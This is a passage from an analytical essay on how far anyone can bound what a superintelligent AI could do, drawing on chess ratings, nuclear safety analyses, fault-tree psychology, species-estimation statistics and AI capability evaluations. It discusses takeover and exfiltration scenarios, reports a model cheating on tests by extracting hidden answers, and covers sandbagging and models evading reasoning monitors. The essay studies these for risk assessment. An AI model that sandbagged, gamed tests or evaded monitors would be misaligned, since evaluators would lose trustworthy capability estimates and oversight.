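In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also described safety as keeping outcomes within a target set, and tried to show that people cannot be certain even of that. They assumed that no intelligent system can know for certain what it will decide before it has thought the matter through. If people had a fairly simple procedure for predicting whether a system's decisions would be safe, a sufficiently intelligent system could run it on itself and learn the result of its thinking in advance, which contradicts the assumption. They admitted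 that the assumption rests on intuition and that the argument rules out only certainty. People often predict their own choices with high confidence, for instance that they will not have ice cream for dinner.

### From skill to success

Vinge's principle and related ideas explain why nobody should expect to know a superintelligence's plan, but they do not show that the plan will succeed. People's confidence in Deep Blue also depended on a measured gap in skill, a known goal, and a game in which skill decides the result. Outside games, these conditions hold only partly.

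A chess rating comes from many games against other rated players. Nobody has comparable ratings for winning wars, taking control of companies or escaping from a guarded data centre. A superintelligent system has a large advantage at cognitive tasks by definition, but the definition does not establish how large its advantage would be in any of those contests. The gap also depends on the opponent. Understanding AI expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, with rivals catching up within months, so its opponents would be humans advised by the second-best AI. If a system were 800 Elo points above unaided people but only 100 points above people with such advice, its expected score would fall from 0.99 to 0.64. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports their answer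 that people would not know how to keep the advisers on their side. If they are right, the gap stays wide, but their answer is a claim about control and does not follow from the first system's skill.

Goals are also harder to know than in chess. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win because they had written it to do so. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that companies train modern AI systems and cannot simply write goals into them. They imagine a robot that learns to find a red square in a maze. Once outside with some red paint, it starts painting the ground red, because it had learned to value red ground. Its makers could not have predicted this from its skill at mazes.

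People can sometimes predict part of what an agent will do without knowing its final goal. In Arbital's example, an engineer examines a huge alien machine with metal pipes and superconducting cables. She might recognise that it moves energy efficiently and infer that its makers were highly intelligent, even if she had no idea what the energy was for. By the same reasoning, we might expect a superintelligence to seek energy and computing power whatever its final goal is.

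An unknown goal matters a great deal when forecasting what a superintelligence will do. But a lower bound on what the system could achieve concerns only what would happen if it tried, so the person making the argument can stipulate the goal.

The hardest condition to meet is that skill decides the result. Suppose two chess players settle nine games out of ten by tossing a coin and play only the tenth. A player with an 800-point rating advantage then has an expected score of 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.99, or about 0.55. Because her skill affects so few of the results, she scores only what a 34-point advantage would give her in ordinary chess.

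Understanding AI argues that chess is a poor model of the world because both players can see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, and the two sides start with equal forces. Generals know much less about a battlefield, and an AI trying to take over would start with far fewer resources than governments have. Even in chess, a weaker player who starts with enough extra pieces can beat a stronger one. Understanding AI also notes that physicists and codebreakers such as Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War without gaining much political power, while the less brilliant politicians who controlled the factories and armies stayed in charge. This shows that intelligence does not automatically bring power, but it is weaker evidence about people who try to seize power, since Fermi and Turing were not trying to replace their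 governments.

Another problem is that some contests happen only once. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* argued that under great uncertainty, greater intelligence helps only on average over a long time, and may not matter in a single struggle for control of the world. In chess, a 200-point rating advantage gives an expected score of only 0.76 in one game, but makes victory in a long match very likely. With a large enough advantage, the stronger player can be expected to win even a single game. A planner may also be able to turn one contest into many by making small attempts that set it back little when they fail.

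Finally, a rating predicts results against an opponent, but much of what people hope a superintelligence will achieve does not involve beating anyone. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI* describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's chess grandmasters work together on one move a day against AlphaZero, a program DeepMind revealed in 2017. Its author would bet a life's savings on AlphaZero, but also warns that "superintelligence is not omnipotence". A person can be sure that AlphaZero would beat the grandmasters without knowing whether White can force a win from the starting position, because that depends only on the rules of chess. Similarly, a system that is better at medicine than every doctor might still be unable to cure a particular disease.

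The inference is therefore safest when it compares the system with people. If the goal is fixed and skill strongly affects the result, a system that is clearly better than people should do at least as well as they could with the same resources. Showing that it would reach a particular level beyond that, such as curing a disease or defeating every army, takes evidence about what that level requires as well as evidence about the system.

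### Evidence against "it would think of something"

Some people hold that no evidence could count against the argument from skill. If a critic shows that a plan would fail, or engineers add a safeguard, the argument implies that a superintelligence would find another way. An observation counts against a claim only if the claim makes that observation less likely, and the argument seems to make no observation less likely than any other.

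In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu raised an objection of this kind, mainly against what Yudkowsky and Soares say about the motives of AI systems. They agreed that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from a hostile superintelligence that already exists. But they argued that a theory that makes predictions about future superintelligences and none about the systems before them is "functionally unfalsifiable". The objection is just as serious for claims about abilities. Kraus, who wrote that "intelligence is not the same as power", saw each obstacle in the book's story as a chance to make a takeover harder. AI companies could guard their models better, laboratories that handle dangerous biology could tighten their security, and cheap AI models could read everything a more powerful system writes. Someone who answers every such proposal with "it would think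 of something" is no longer assessing the proposals.

One reader of the essay replied that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, because the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a valid argument remains valid without observations. This is right, but the argument from skill assumes that skill decides the result in the domain in question, and logic cannot establish that because it is a claim about the world.

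A better reply is that the prediction about Deep Blue didn't specify any moves either, yet it was easy to test. Anyone who said that Deep Blue would beat a certain player in a match would have been wrong if it lost. "It would think of something" becomes testable in the same way once the speaker names the system, the result, the resources and the time allowed. For example, someone could predict that a system with a specified amount of computing power and no outside help will get out of a particular simulated network within a week.

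Researchers can test the premise about skill on weaker systems, though nobody can run the test on a superintelligence today. They could give more and less capable systems the same realistic task, such as getting past human defenders in a simulated company, and measure how the success rate changes as the gap in skill grows. If much more capable systems did no better, that would be evidence against the claim for tasks of that kind. The evidence would be stronger if the same result held across many domains, particularly those that takeover scenarios depend on, such as persuasion and security.

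Claims about uncontainability could be tested differently. Before each trial, experts would list every way they can think of for the system to succeed. If the systems were clearly superhuman and nearly all their successes were still on the lists, that would be good evidence that people understand the options better than the theory allows. Claims of efficiency are even easier to refute, because if one person can reliably predict a system's mistakes in a domain, the system is not efficient relative to her in that domain.

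Even ten trials could strongly favour one forecast over another. Suppose a believer expects a system to succeed in 90% of trials, a sceptic expects 50%, and the system succeeds in five out of ten. This result is about 165 times more likely on the sceptic's figure than on the believer's, so someone who initially found the two equally plausible should now strongly favour the sceptic's. If the believer had predicted only that the system would think of something, the same trials would not have counted against that prediction.

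He can still say, perhaps correctly, that the system was not smart enough and that a real superintelligence would have succeeded. In chess, an advantage of 50 rating points gives an expected score of only 0.57, so a few losses by a slightly stronger player are weak evidence about how a much stronger one would do. But he needs to say before the trials how large a gap in ability he thinks is enough. If he raises the figure after every failure, no one can use his claim to predict how a particular system will do. Sceptics who are sure that something would always stop a superintelligence should likewise say in advance which successes would change their minds.

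## When a list of possibilities is complete enough to give an upper bound

A sceptic can try to establish an upper bound by listing every way she can think of for a system to reach some result, showing that none of them would work, and concluding that the system cannot reach it. Her list contains only some of the plans in the option set, so the argument succeeds only if the list is complete, meaning that it leaves out nothing that matters.

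A list can omit plans and still give a valid upper bound, as long as no missing plan could achieve more than the bound. But the sceptic then has to show this about plans she has not thought of. Adding an entry for "everything else" makes any list technically complete, but she would still have to say how much the plans in that entry could achieve.

People can sometimes list possibilities completely enough to give an upper bound. Physicists have relied on lists of nuclear reactions to predict the greatest effect a bomb could have, once successfully and once with disastrous results.

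### Igniting the atmosphere

During the Second World War, some physicists developing the atomic bomb worried that its heat might start a chain reaction in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. If that energy made the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere.

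In a 1946 report, LA-602, three scientists from the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, calculated whether a nuclear bomb could start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their main finding, that such a reaction was unlikely "whatever the temperature" of the heated air. They compared the energy that fusion would add to hot air with the energy that the air's electrons would radiate away, and the losses were always larger. The comparison depended on how hot the air was and not on what had heated it, so they did not need a list of possible bombs.

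The scientists needed a list of reactions, and air has few enough ingredients that they could consider each in turn. Oxygen and the rare gases are much more stable than nitrogen and would release comparatively little energy. They considered hydrogen separately because an explosion at sea could throw up clouds of steam. They also checked whether particles produced by one reaction could set off others.

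Wherever they were unsure of a number, they chose the most dangerous value. They assumed that each nitrogen reaction released the full 17.7 MeV and that all this energy stayed where it was produced. For collisions between nitrogen nuclei, they assumed a reaction cross-section, or effective target size, of two barns. Experiments that fired neutrons and helium nuclei at nitrogen had found values no larger than about an eighth of a barn.

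Even with these assumptions the losses exceeded the gains, though the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at a temperature just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees. The scientists thought that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature, and they found that a region that large would also lose energy in another way. They still allowed a remote chance that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and they wanted more research because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

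In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski said the physicists were confident because the laws of nuclear reactions were straightforward and fairly well understood. He then discussed the fear of a runaway process in machine intelligence, for which nobody has comparable laws.

### The Castle Bravo test

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons (equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT) and estimated a range of 4 to 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* puts the expected yield at five to six megatons, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts it at six to seven. Los Alamos, which designed the bomb, reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles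 and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

The error came from the fuel, a compound of lithium and heavy hydrogen. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which the designers expected to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses very easily. Most of the rest was lithium-7, whose contribution they left out of their prediction. As The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon Almost Killed The People Who Helped Build* explains, neutrons from the explosion also turned lithium-7 into tritium and helium, and the extra tritium made the explosion much larger.

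The designers had a complete list of the fuel's ingredients, including lithium-7, but their list of reactions left one out. The top of their range was 2 megatons above their best guess. That may have been a sensible allowance for errors in the reactions they had counted, but it was far too small to cover the one they had missed.

A little algebra shows when such an allowance is enough. Suppose several known causes contribute c₁, c₂ and so on to a total effect, and an analyst replaces each with a deliberately high estimate, u₁, u₂ and so on. Let r be the contribution of everything she has left out. The true total is the sum of the c's plus r, so the sum of her estimates is an upper bound only if

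r ≤ (u₁ − c₁) + (u₂ − c₂) + …

Exaggerating the known causes gives some protection against unknown ones. Suppose LA-602 overstated the energy from nitrogen reactions by a factor of ten at the temperature where losses were 1.6 times the assumed gains. If the assumed gains are set to 1, the true gains would be 0.1, and an omitted reaction would have to contribute another 1.5 to start a fire, which is 15 times the energy nitrogen would really release. We can be more confident that physicists missed no reaction that large than that they missed none at all.

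Both calculations add up physical effects, while a superintelligence would choose among plans. In a rich domain nobody can list all the plans, but people can sometimes list what every plan would need. For example, to send a file out of a guarded data centre, a system needs some channel, such as a network cable, a radio signal or a person carrying a disk. If guards have closed every channel, they don't need to imagine each trick for using one. But their list of channels could be incomplete. The evolutionary program that made its clock circuit out of a radio used a channel that the researchers probably would not have listed.

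### Missing branches in a fault tree

People who know that a list is incomplete may still greatly underestimate how much is missing. The classic evidence comes from *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure, such as a car that will not start, and divides its possible causes into branches. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how likely a complicated system is to fail.

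*Facts vs. Fears* (1980) describes the psychologists' method and results in more detail. They asked college students to imagine 100 trips delayed by at least a minute because a car would not start, and to estimate how many of the delays had each cause. One group of 93 students saw a full tree, with branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine, mischief and "all other problems". Two smaller groups saw trees with three of the six named branches removed. The instructions for all the groups said that the named categories probably did not cover every possibility.

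Students who noticed what was missing should have moved its share into "all other problems". In the full tree, the starting system, ignition and mischief together accounted for 39.0% of the delays, and other problems for 7.8%. With those three branches removed, "all other problems" should have received 46.8%. The psychologists also gave this version to professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and compared them with 13 mechanics who saw the full tree.

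| People who saw a pruned tree | Branches removed | Share due to "all other problems" | Share they gave it |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

When a fault tree omitted some reasons a car might not start, the students moved only 16% of the omitted causes' share to "all other problems" in one version and 28% in the other. They gave most of the rest to the causes still listed. For example, the battery's share rose from 26.4% to 43.2% when the tree left out the starting system, ignition and mischief. In a second study, people who saw pruned trees also thought a car was less likely to fail to start.

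Slovic and colleagues wrote that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students were. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share, though the groups were small. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still did not fully correct for the missing branches.

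Some of the students may have sensibly assumed that whoever drew the tree would have included the most important causes. But readers of an expert's risk assessment can make the same assumption, and they will be misled if the expert has overlooked something.

Past events can have the same effect as a printed list. Slovic and colleagues quote 1962 research by the geographer Robert Kates, who found that people who managed property on flood plains seemed to treat recent floods as an upper bound on the losses worth worrying about. They had difficulty imagining a flood larger than any they had seen.

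### Unpacking "all other causes"

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description has some support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it. If s(H) is the support for one hypothesis and s(A) is the support for its alternative, the judged probability of H is

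P(H, A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A)).

Describing a hypothesis in more detail, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, usually makes people judge it more probable. For example, they give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although both descriptions cover the same deaths.

For example, suppose the named causes of a failure have a total support of 6 and "all other causes" has a support of 1. The judged probability of another cause is 1/7, or about 14%. If someone then divides the other causes into three specific causes and a remainder, each with a support of 1, their total support is 4 and their judged probability rises to 4/10, or 40%, even though nobody has learned anything new about how often they occur.

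Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%, even though a telephone number gives no hint about family size. This suggests that people don't overestimate simply because they take the extra detail as a hint from the experimenter.

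Support theory also implies that when people judge just two alternatives, one of which must be true, their probabilities add up to 100%. *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, by Idson, Krantz and colleagues, reports experiments in which the sum was sometimes above 100% and sometimes below it. The theory's formula is therefore an incomplete account of how people judge probabilities, and nobody can use it to calculate exactly how far to correct an estimate.

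Unpacking does not reliably make an estimate more accurate either. It helps people who have forgotten important causes, but people who judge many specific causes separately can easily assign them probabilities that total more than 100%. In the argument about superintelligence, a critic who has refuted four named routes to a takeover will tend to give too little weight to "some other route", while someone who has just described twenty routes may give them too much. A reader can partly guard against both errors by estimating the probability of a takeover by any route before and after reading a list, then asking what she has learned that justifies the difference.

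### Completeness in reactor safety

Nuclear engineers cannot wait for enough reactor accidents to measure how often they happen, so they rely heavily on fault trees. The *Reactor Safety Study*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, combined the failure rates of many parts to estimate the chance that a reactor's core would melt. According to Slovic and colleagues, the study's experts set their error bounds by a method that tends to produce overconfidence. In experiments, when people tried to choose bounds with a 98% chance of containing the true value, the value fell outside them 20% to 50% of the time. A committee that reviewed the study in 1978 was certain that the study's error bounds were too narrow, and blamed poor data and statistics, but could not say how much wider the bounds should be.

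Better data on each part would not reveal a cause that the tree omitted. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. Suppose each of five systems has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.01^5, or one in ten billion. A one in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables all five would make the true figure about a million times higher. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the operators repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem and took the wrong actions, partly because of inadequate training and a badly designed control room.

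The Commission's later guidance separates three kinds of uncertainty. Parameter uncertainty concerns numbers in the model, such as how often a valve sticks. Model uncertainty concerns how to represent something, such as operators' behavior in an emergency. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the model leaves out.

If analysts know that a model excludes earthquakes, for example, they can add them or use pessimistic assumptions to show that earthquakes would contribute very little to the risk. They cannot do this for a cause nobody has thought of. The calculated chance of a core melt covers only the causes in the model, so the total risk could be higher even if every number in the model is right.

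For this reason the Commission does not base its decisions on the calculated risk alone. It also requires safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection that should not all fail together. A strong containment building, for instance, can hold in radioactive material after a core melt even if nobody foresaw what caused the melt. This reduces the harm from an incomplete list, although an unforeseen event could also damage the building.

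When a technology has a long enough history, we can use its record to estimate how much a list of possibilities has missed. Slovic and colleagues reported that about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir was first filled. That figure covers all causes of failure, including those engineers had not thought of. If the fault tree for an ordinary new dam gives a total risk of one in a million, its designers should suspect they left something out.

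### Estimating how much remains unseen

A record can also show how likely the next observation is to be of a new kind. The standard method is the Good–Turing estimate, named after Alan Turing and I. J. Good, the mathematician who wrote about an intelligence explosion. Let n be the number of observations so far and f₁ the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. Then the chance that the next observation is of a new kind is about

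U = f₁ / n.

Suppose an AI system breaks into a test network 200 times, and analysts sort the break-ins into 15 methods. It used nine of the methods repeatedly and six only once. The chance that the next break-in uses a new method is about 6/200, or 3%.

This works because six of the 200 break-ins used a method that appears only once, so a break-in picked at random has a 3% chance of using a method that none of the other 199 used. The next break-in has almost the same chance of introducing a new method, provided that the system keeps choosing methods in the same way and its choices do not depend on earlier ones.

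The estimate covers only how often new methods appear. A method with a 3% chance of appearing could do far more harm than the other 15, so even a reliable estimate of U gives no upper bound on V*.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the same idea to software testing. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of varied inputs to another program to try to make it fail. If it finds no fault, the tested program might still have one, and testers want to know how likely the fuzzer is to find it if they continue. *STADS* treated the fuzzer like an ecologist who catches insects in a forest to estimate how many species are still undiscovered. A species here was a path, meaning the sequence of steps the tested program takes in response to an input, together with whether the program crashed.

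He ran a popular fuzzer called AFL on libjpeg-turbo, a library that web browsers use to read images. After 12 hours, AFL had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about 447/63,600,000, or 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had appeared once, so the chance had fallen to about 8 in ten million. AFL had not caused a crash, and any crash would be a new species, so the same figure was also an estimated upper bound on the chance that the next input would cause one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes using the estimate this way when a search has exposed no errors.

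This bound applies to a single input. At that rate, AFL would need about 1.3 million more inputs on average to find a new path, which would take around 15 minutes.

Böhme also estimated how many paths AFL could ever find, using a formula from ecology known as the Chao1 estimator:

estimated total = S + ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂),

where S is the number of paths found so far and f₂ is the number that have appeared exactly twice. After a day, AFL had found about 5,100 paths, and 42 had appeared twice. The formula adds roughly 107, for a total of about 5,200, which suggested that AFL had already found 98% of them. But by the end of a week it had found 5,392, more than the total that the formula had predicted.

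The method still correctly showed that new paths were becoming rare. But the formula assumes that the way of searching stays the same, while AFL uses what it finds to choose its later inputs. This mismatch also caused a larger error early in the test. After ten minutes, AFL had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and a related formula predicted that it would reach 71.7% by 15 minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%, a jump Böhme attributed to the way AFL adapts its search.

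### A more capable searcher

A searcher that learns as it goes can make the estimate inaccurate, and a different, much more capable searcher can make it irrelevant. Böhme stated that his statistical claims applied only to inputs AFL could generate from its starting files with its own methods of altering them. Inputs that AFL could never produce don't affect its results, even if someone else could easily write them.

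Suppose the image library contains a flaw that appears only when eight particular bytes of a file have the right values. A fuzzer that fills in those bytes at random has one chance in 2^64, or about one in 18 billion billion, of triggering the flaw with each input. The fuzzer could run for years without finding the flaw, and from its record there would seem to be almost nothing left to find. A programmer who read the library's code might notice the condition and trigger the flaw on the first try.

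The old estimate can limit a new searcher only if we know how different the two are. Suppose the new searcher is at most k times as likely as the old one to try each kind of thing that the old one has not yet found. Adding up those chances gives

U_new ≤ k × U_old.

If k is 1,000 and the old searcher has 8 chances in ten million of finding something new, the new searcher has at most about one chance in 1,250 on its next attempt. In the eight-byte example, k is at least 18 billion billion, so the formula gives a limit far above 1, which rules nothing out.

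A record of human ideas is not enough by itself to bound what a superintelligence could think of. Suppose investigators examine every known bank fraud of the past twenty years and find that criminals used almost every method more than once. They can reasonably expect the next human fraudster to use a familiar method. But a superintelligence might notice a weakness in the banks' software that no person would find in a century of trying. The list of past frauds includes only methods that people thought of, so the investigators would need to know something about the software to rule this out.

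## Lower bounds in AI risk assessment: tests, thresholds and caution

AI companies have to decide whether to train and release a model before anyone knows everything it could do. Their main evidence comes from tests in which the model attempts tasks such as breaking into a program or carrying out research. If the model succeeds, it can do the task, but if it fails, the task may be beyond it or the testers may not have got its best work out of it.

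Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Call each combination of these a set-up, and let s(e) be the model's score under set-up e. Then

max s(e) over the set-ups tried ≤ max s(e) over all possible set-ups.

Tests give a lower bound on what a system can achieve, as a list of written scenarios does. Testers try only a few set-ups, and the one that gets the best performance may not be among them.

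### Two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games that come without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gave it to GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference came from the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserved Astra's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compressed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run scored higher and cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, so lower spending does not explain the Standard run's lower score.

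ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did. On the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%, and Astra did better with no extra reasoning (35.2%) than with a little (17.5%). On the Provider Adapter, the score never fell below 96.7%. Someone who saw only the Standard results might reasonably have taken 62.7% as about the best Astra could do, and so underestimated it by 37 points.

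Estimating what a model can do requires the best elicitation available, but the Standard harness is still useful for comparing models, because a fair comparison needs equal elicitation and the harness gives every model the same simple interface. Many news reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the comparison to 62.7% against 7.8%.

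### What a success shows

A success gives a lower bound only if it is genuine. When Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known security flaws into working attacks, OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the model's training data. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported, which it could hardly have done from memory.

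A genuine success may also be weak evidence of ability at different work. ARC Prize declined to call Astra an artificial general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate the length of the research tasks AI can complete in practice. He thought that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong. His data are a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a lower bound on messier work. They don't set an upper bound, though, because people doing their ordinary jobs aren't trying to find the most a model can do.

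With these cautions, tests of existing models also support lower bounds on what a superintelligence could do. It should be able to find the flaws Astra found, given the same access and computing power, but Astra's failures set no upper limit on its abilities.

### When a test suite runs out

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures them by the length of the tasks they can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks. The model then tries each task, usually six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two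 hours, though the model may finish much sooner.

To locate that point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. When a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR has very little data for fitting the upper end of the curve. In May 2026 METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as "at least 16 hours". It warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks, so the true figure could have been 20 hours or 200.

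The next month METR (2026) ran into a further problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counted it as cheating when a model exploited a bug in the test or used a method that the task prohibited. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
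|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

At 40 hours a week, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. The interval is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which may underrate the model, since a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the work. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

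How best to treat a stolen answer depends on what is being assessed. It is weak evidence of whether Sol could do AI research but direct evidence of whether Sol could get past security measures, so anyone planning to hold a system in a guarded data centre should take it into account.

METR still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not enable fully automated AI research. It relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a sensible way to forecast, but a trend does not set an upper limit on what a model can do. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its own argument that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

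METR updated its tests in November. In the title of their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models had to design new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the tests are, for now, hard enough again to measure further improvement. But people have to mark this kind of work, which is slow, and a poor result may still reflect weak elicitation.

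### The upper bound that repeated failure allows

Statistics does give an upper bound from failures, under strict conditions. Suppose a model fails a task in all n attempts. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest success rate that remains reasonably compatible with the result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

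The 3 in the short formula, 3/n, appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If a model fails all 100 trials, the exact upper bound on its success rate is 2.95%, and the short formula gives 3%. Testers can then say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%, meaning that a model with a higher rate would have succeeded at least once in more than 95% of such experiments.

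Three per cent may be far too high for comfort. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 37% chance of failing all 100 attempts, but if criminals ran it 1,000 times they could expect about ten successes. To show that the rate is below one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts without a success. With only six attempts, METR's usual number for each task, six failures put the rate below 39%. (The short formula is inaccurate for so few attempts.)

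Even these figures assume that every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. Ten attempts at each of ten tasks may not meet those conditions. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model either always or never succeeds at a given task, repeat attempts add no information. The 100 failures then count as only ten, and the bound on the share of such tasks that the model can do rises from 3% to 26%.

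The test tasks must also resemble the real-world tasks that matter, the scorers must recognise successes, and the testers must report every attempt. The formula no longer applies if they stop counting after a long run of failures or leave out an inconvenient success.

The elicitation also has to stay the same, because the 3% applies to one model with particular prompts, tools, training and computing budget. A user who gives the model better tools or trains it further may get a different success rate. Astra's two scores show how much changing the harness can matter, and no number of extra runs on the Standard harness would have revealed the other score.

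Finally, the upper bound depends on the system trying to succeed. A model that fails on purpose is sandbagging. If a model sandbags in a randomly chosen 90% of attempts, it makes a real effort in only about ten of the 100, and its success rate when it tries could be as high as about 30%. If it sandbags every time, the failures give no upper bound.

Testers look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, partly by reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an AI-assisted review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was probably not sandbagging, but that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. In November 2026, thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's finding that its newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising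 when it was in a test. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These results make it harder to trust that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, though they are not evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra sandbagged.

### Inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The simplest kind is an inability argument, which holds that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing. For example, someone might argue that a model cannot take over a company's servers because any takeover requires writing a certain kind of attack, which the model cannot do. This argument needs both a complete account of the routes to the harm and an upper bound on the model's skill at writing attacks.

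This is often convincing for weak models because the margin is wide. In late 2025 METR considered whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI programming model, might automate AI research or copy itself beyond its owners' control. METR estimated the model's 50% time horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, found it in line with the existing trend, and judged the risk low.

Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours and that better elicitation could triple any measured horizon. (Both numbers are invented.) Tripling the top of METR's range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives only 17.5 hours. But a model that METR measured at 16 hours could reach 48, so the inability argument would fail even though the measured horizon was well below the danger level. The closer a model's measured horizon is to the threshold, the less elicitation has to improve to change the conclusion.

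### From "cannot" to "cannot rule out"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to capability thresholds. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems and build working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

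OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level. The company had not yet shown that Astra could do these things, but its preliminary results were strong enough that it could no longer defend an upper bound below the threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

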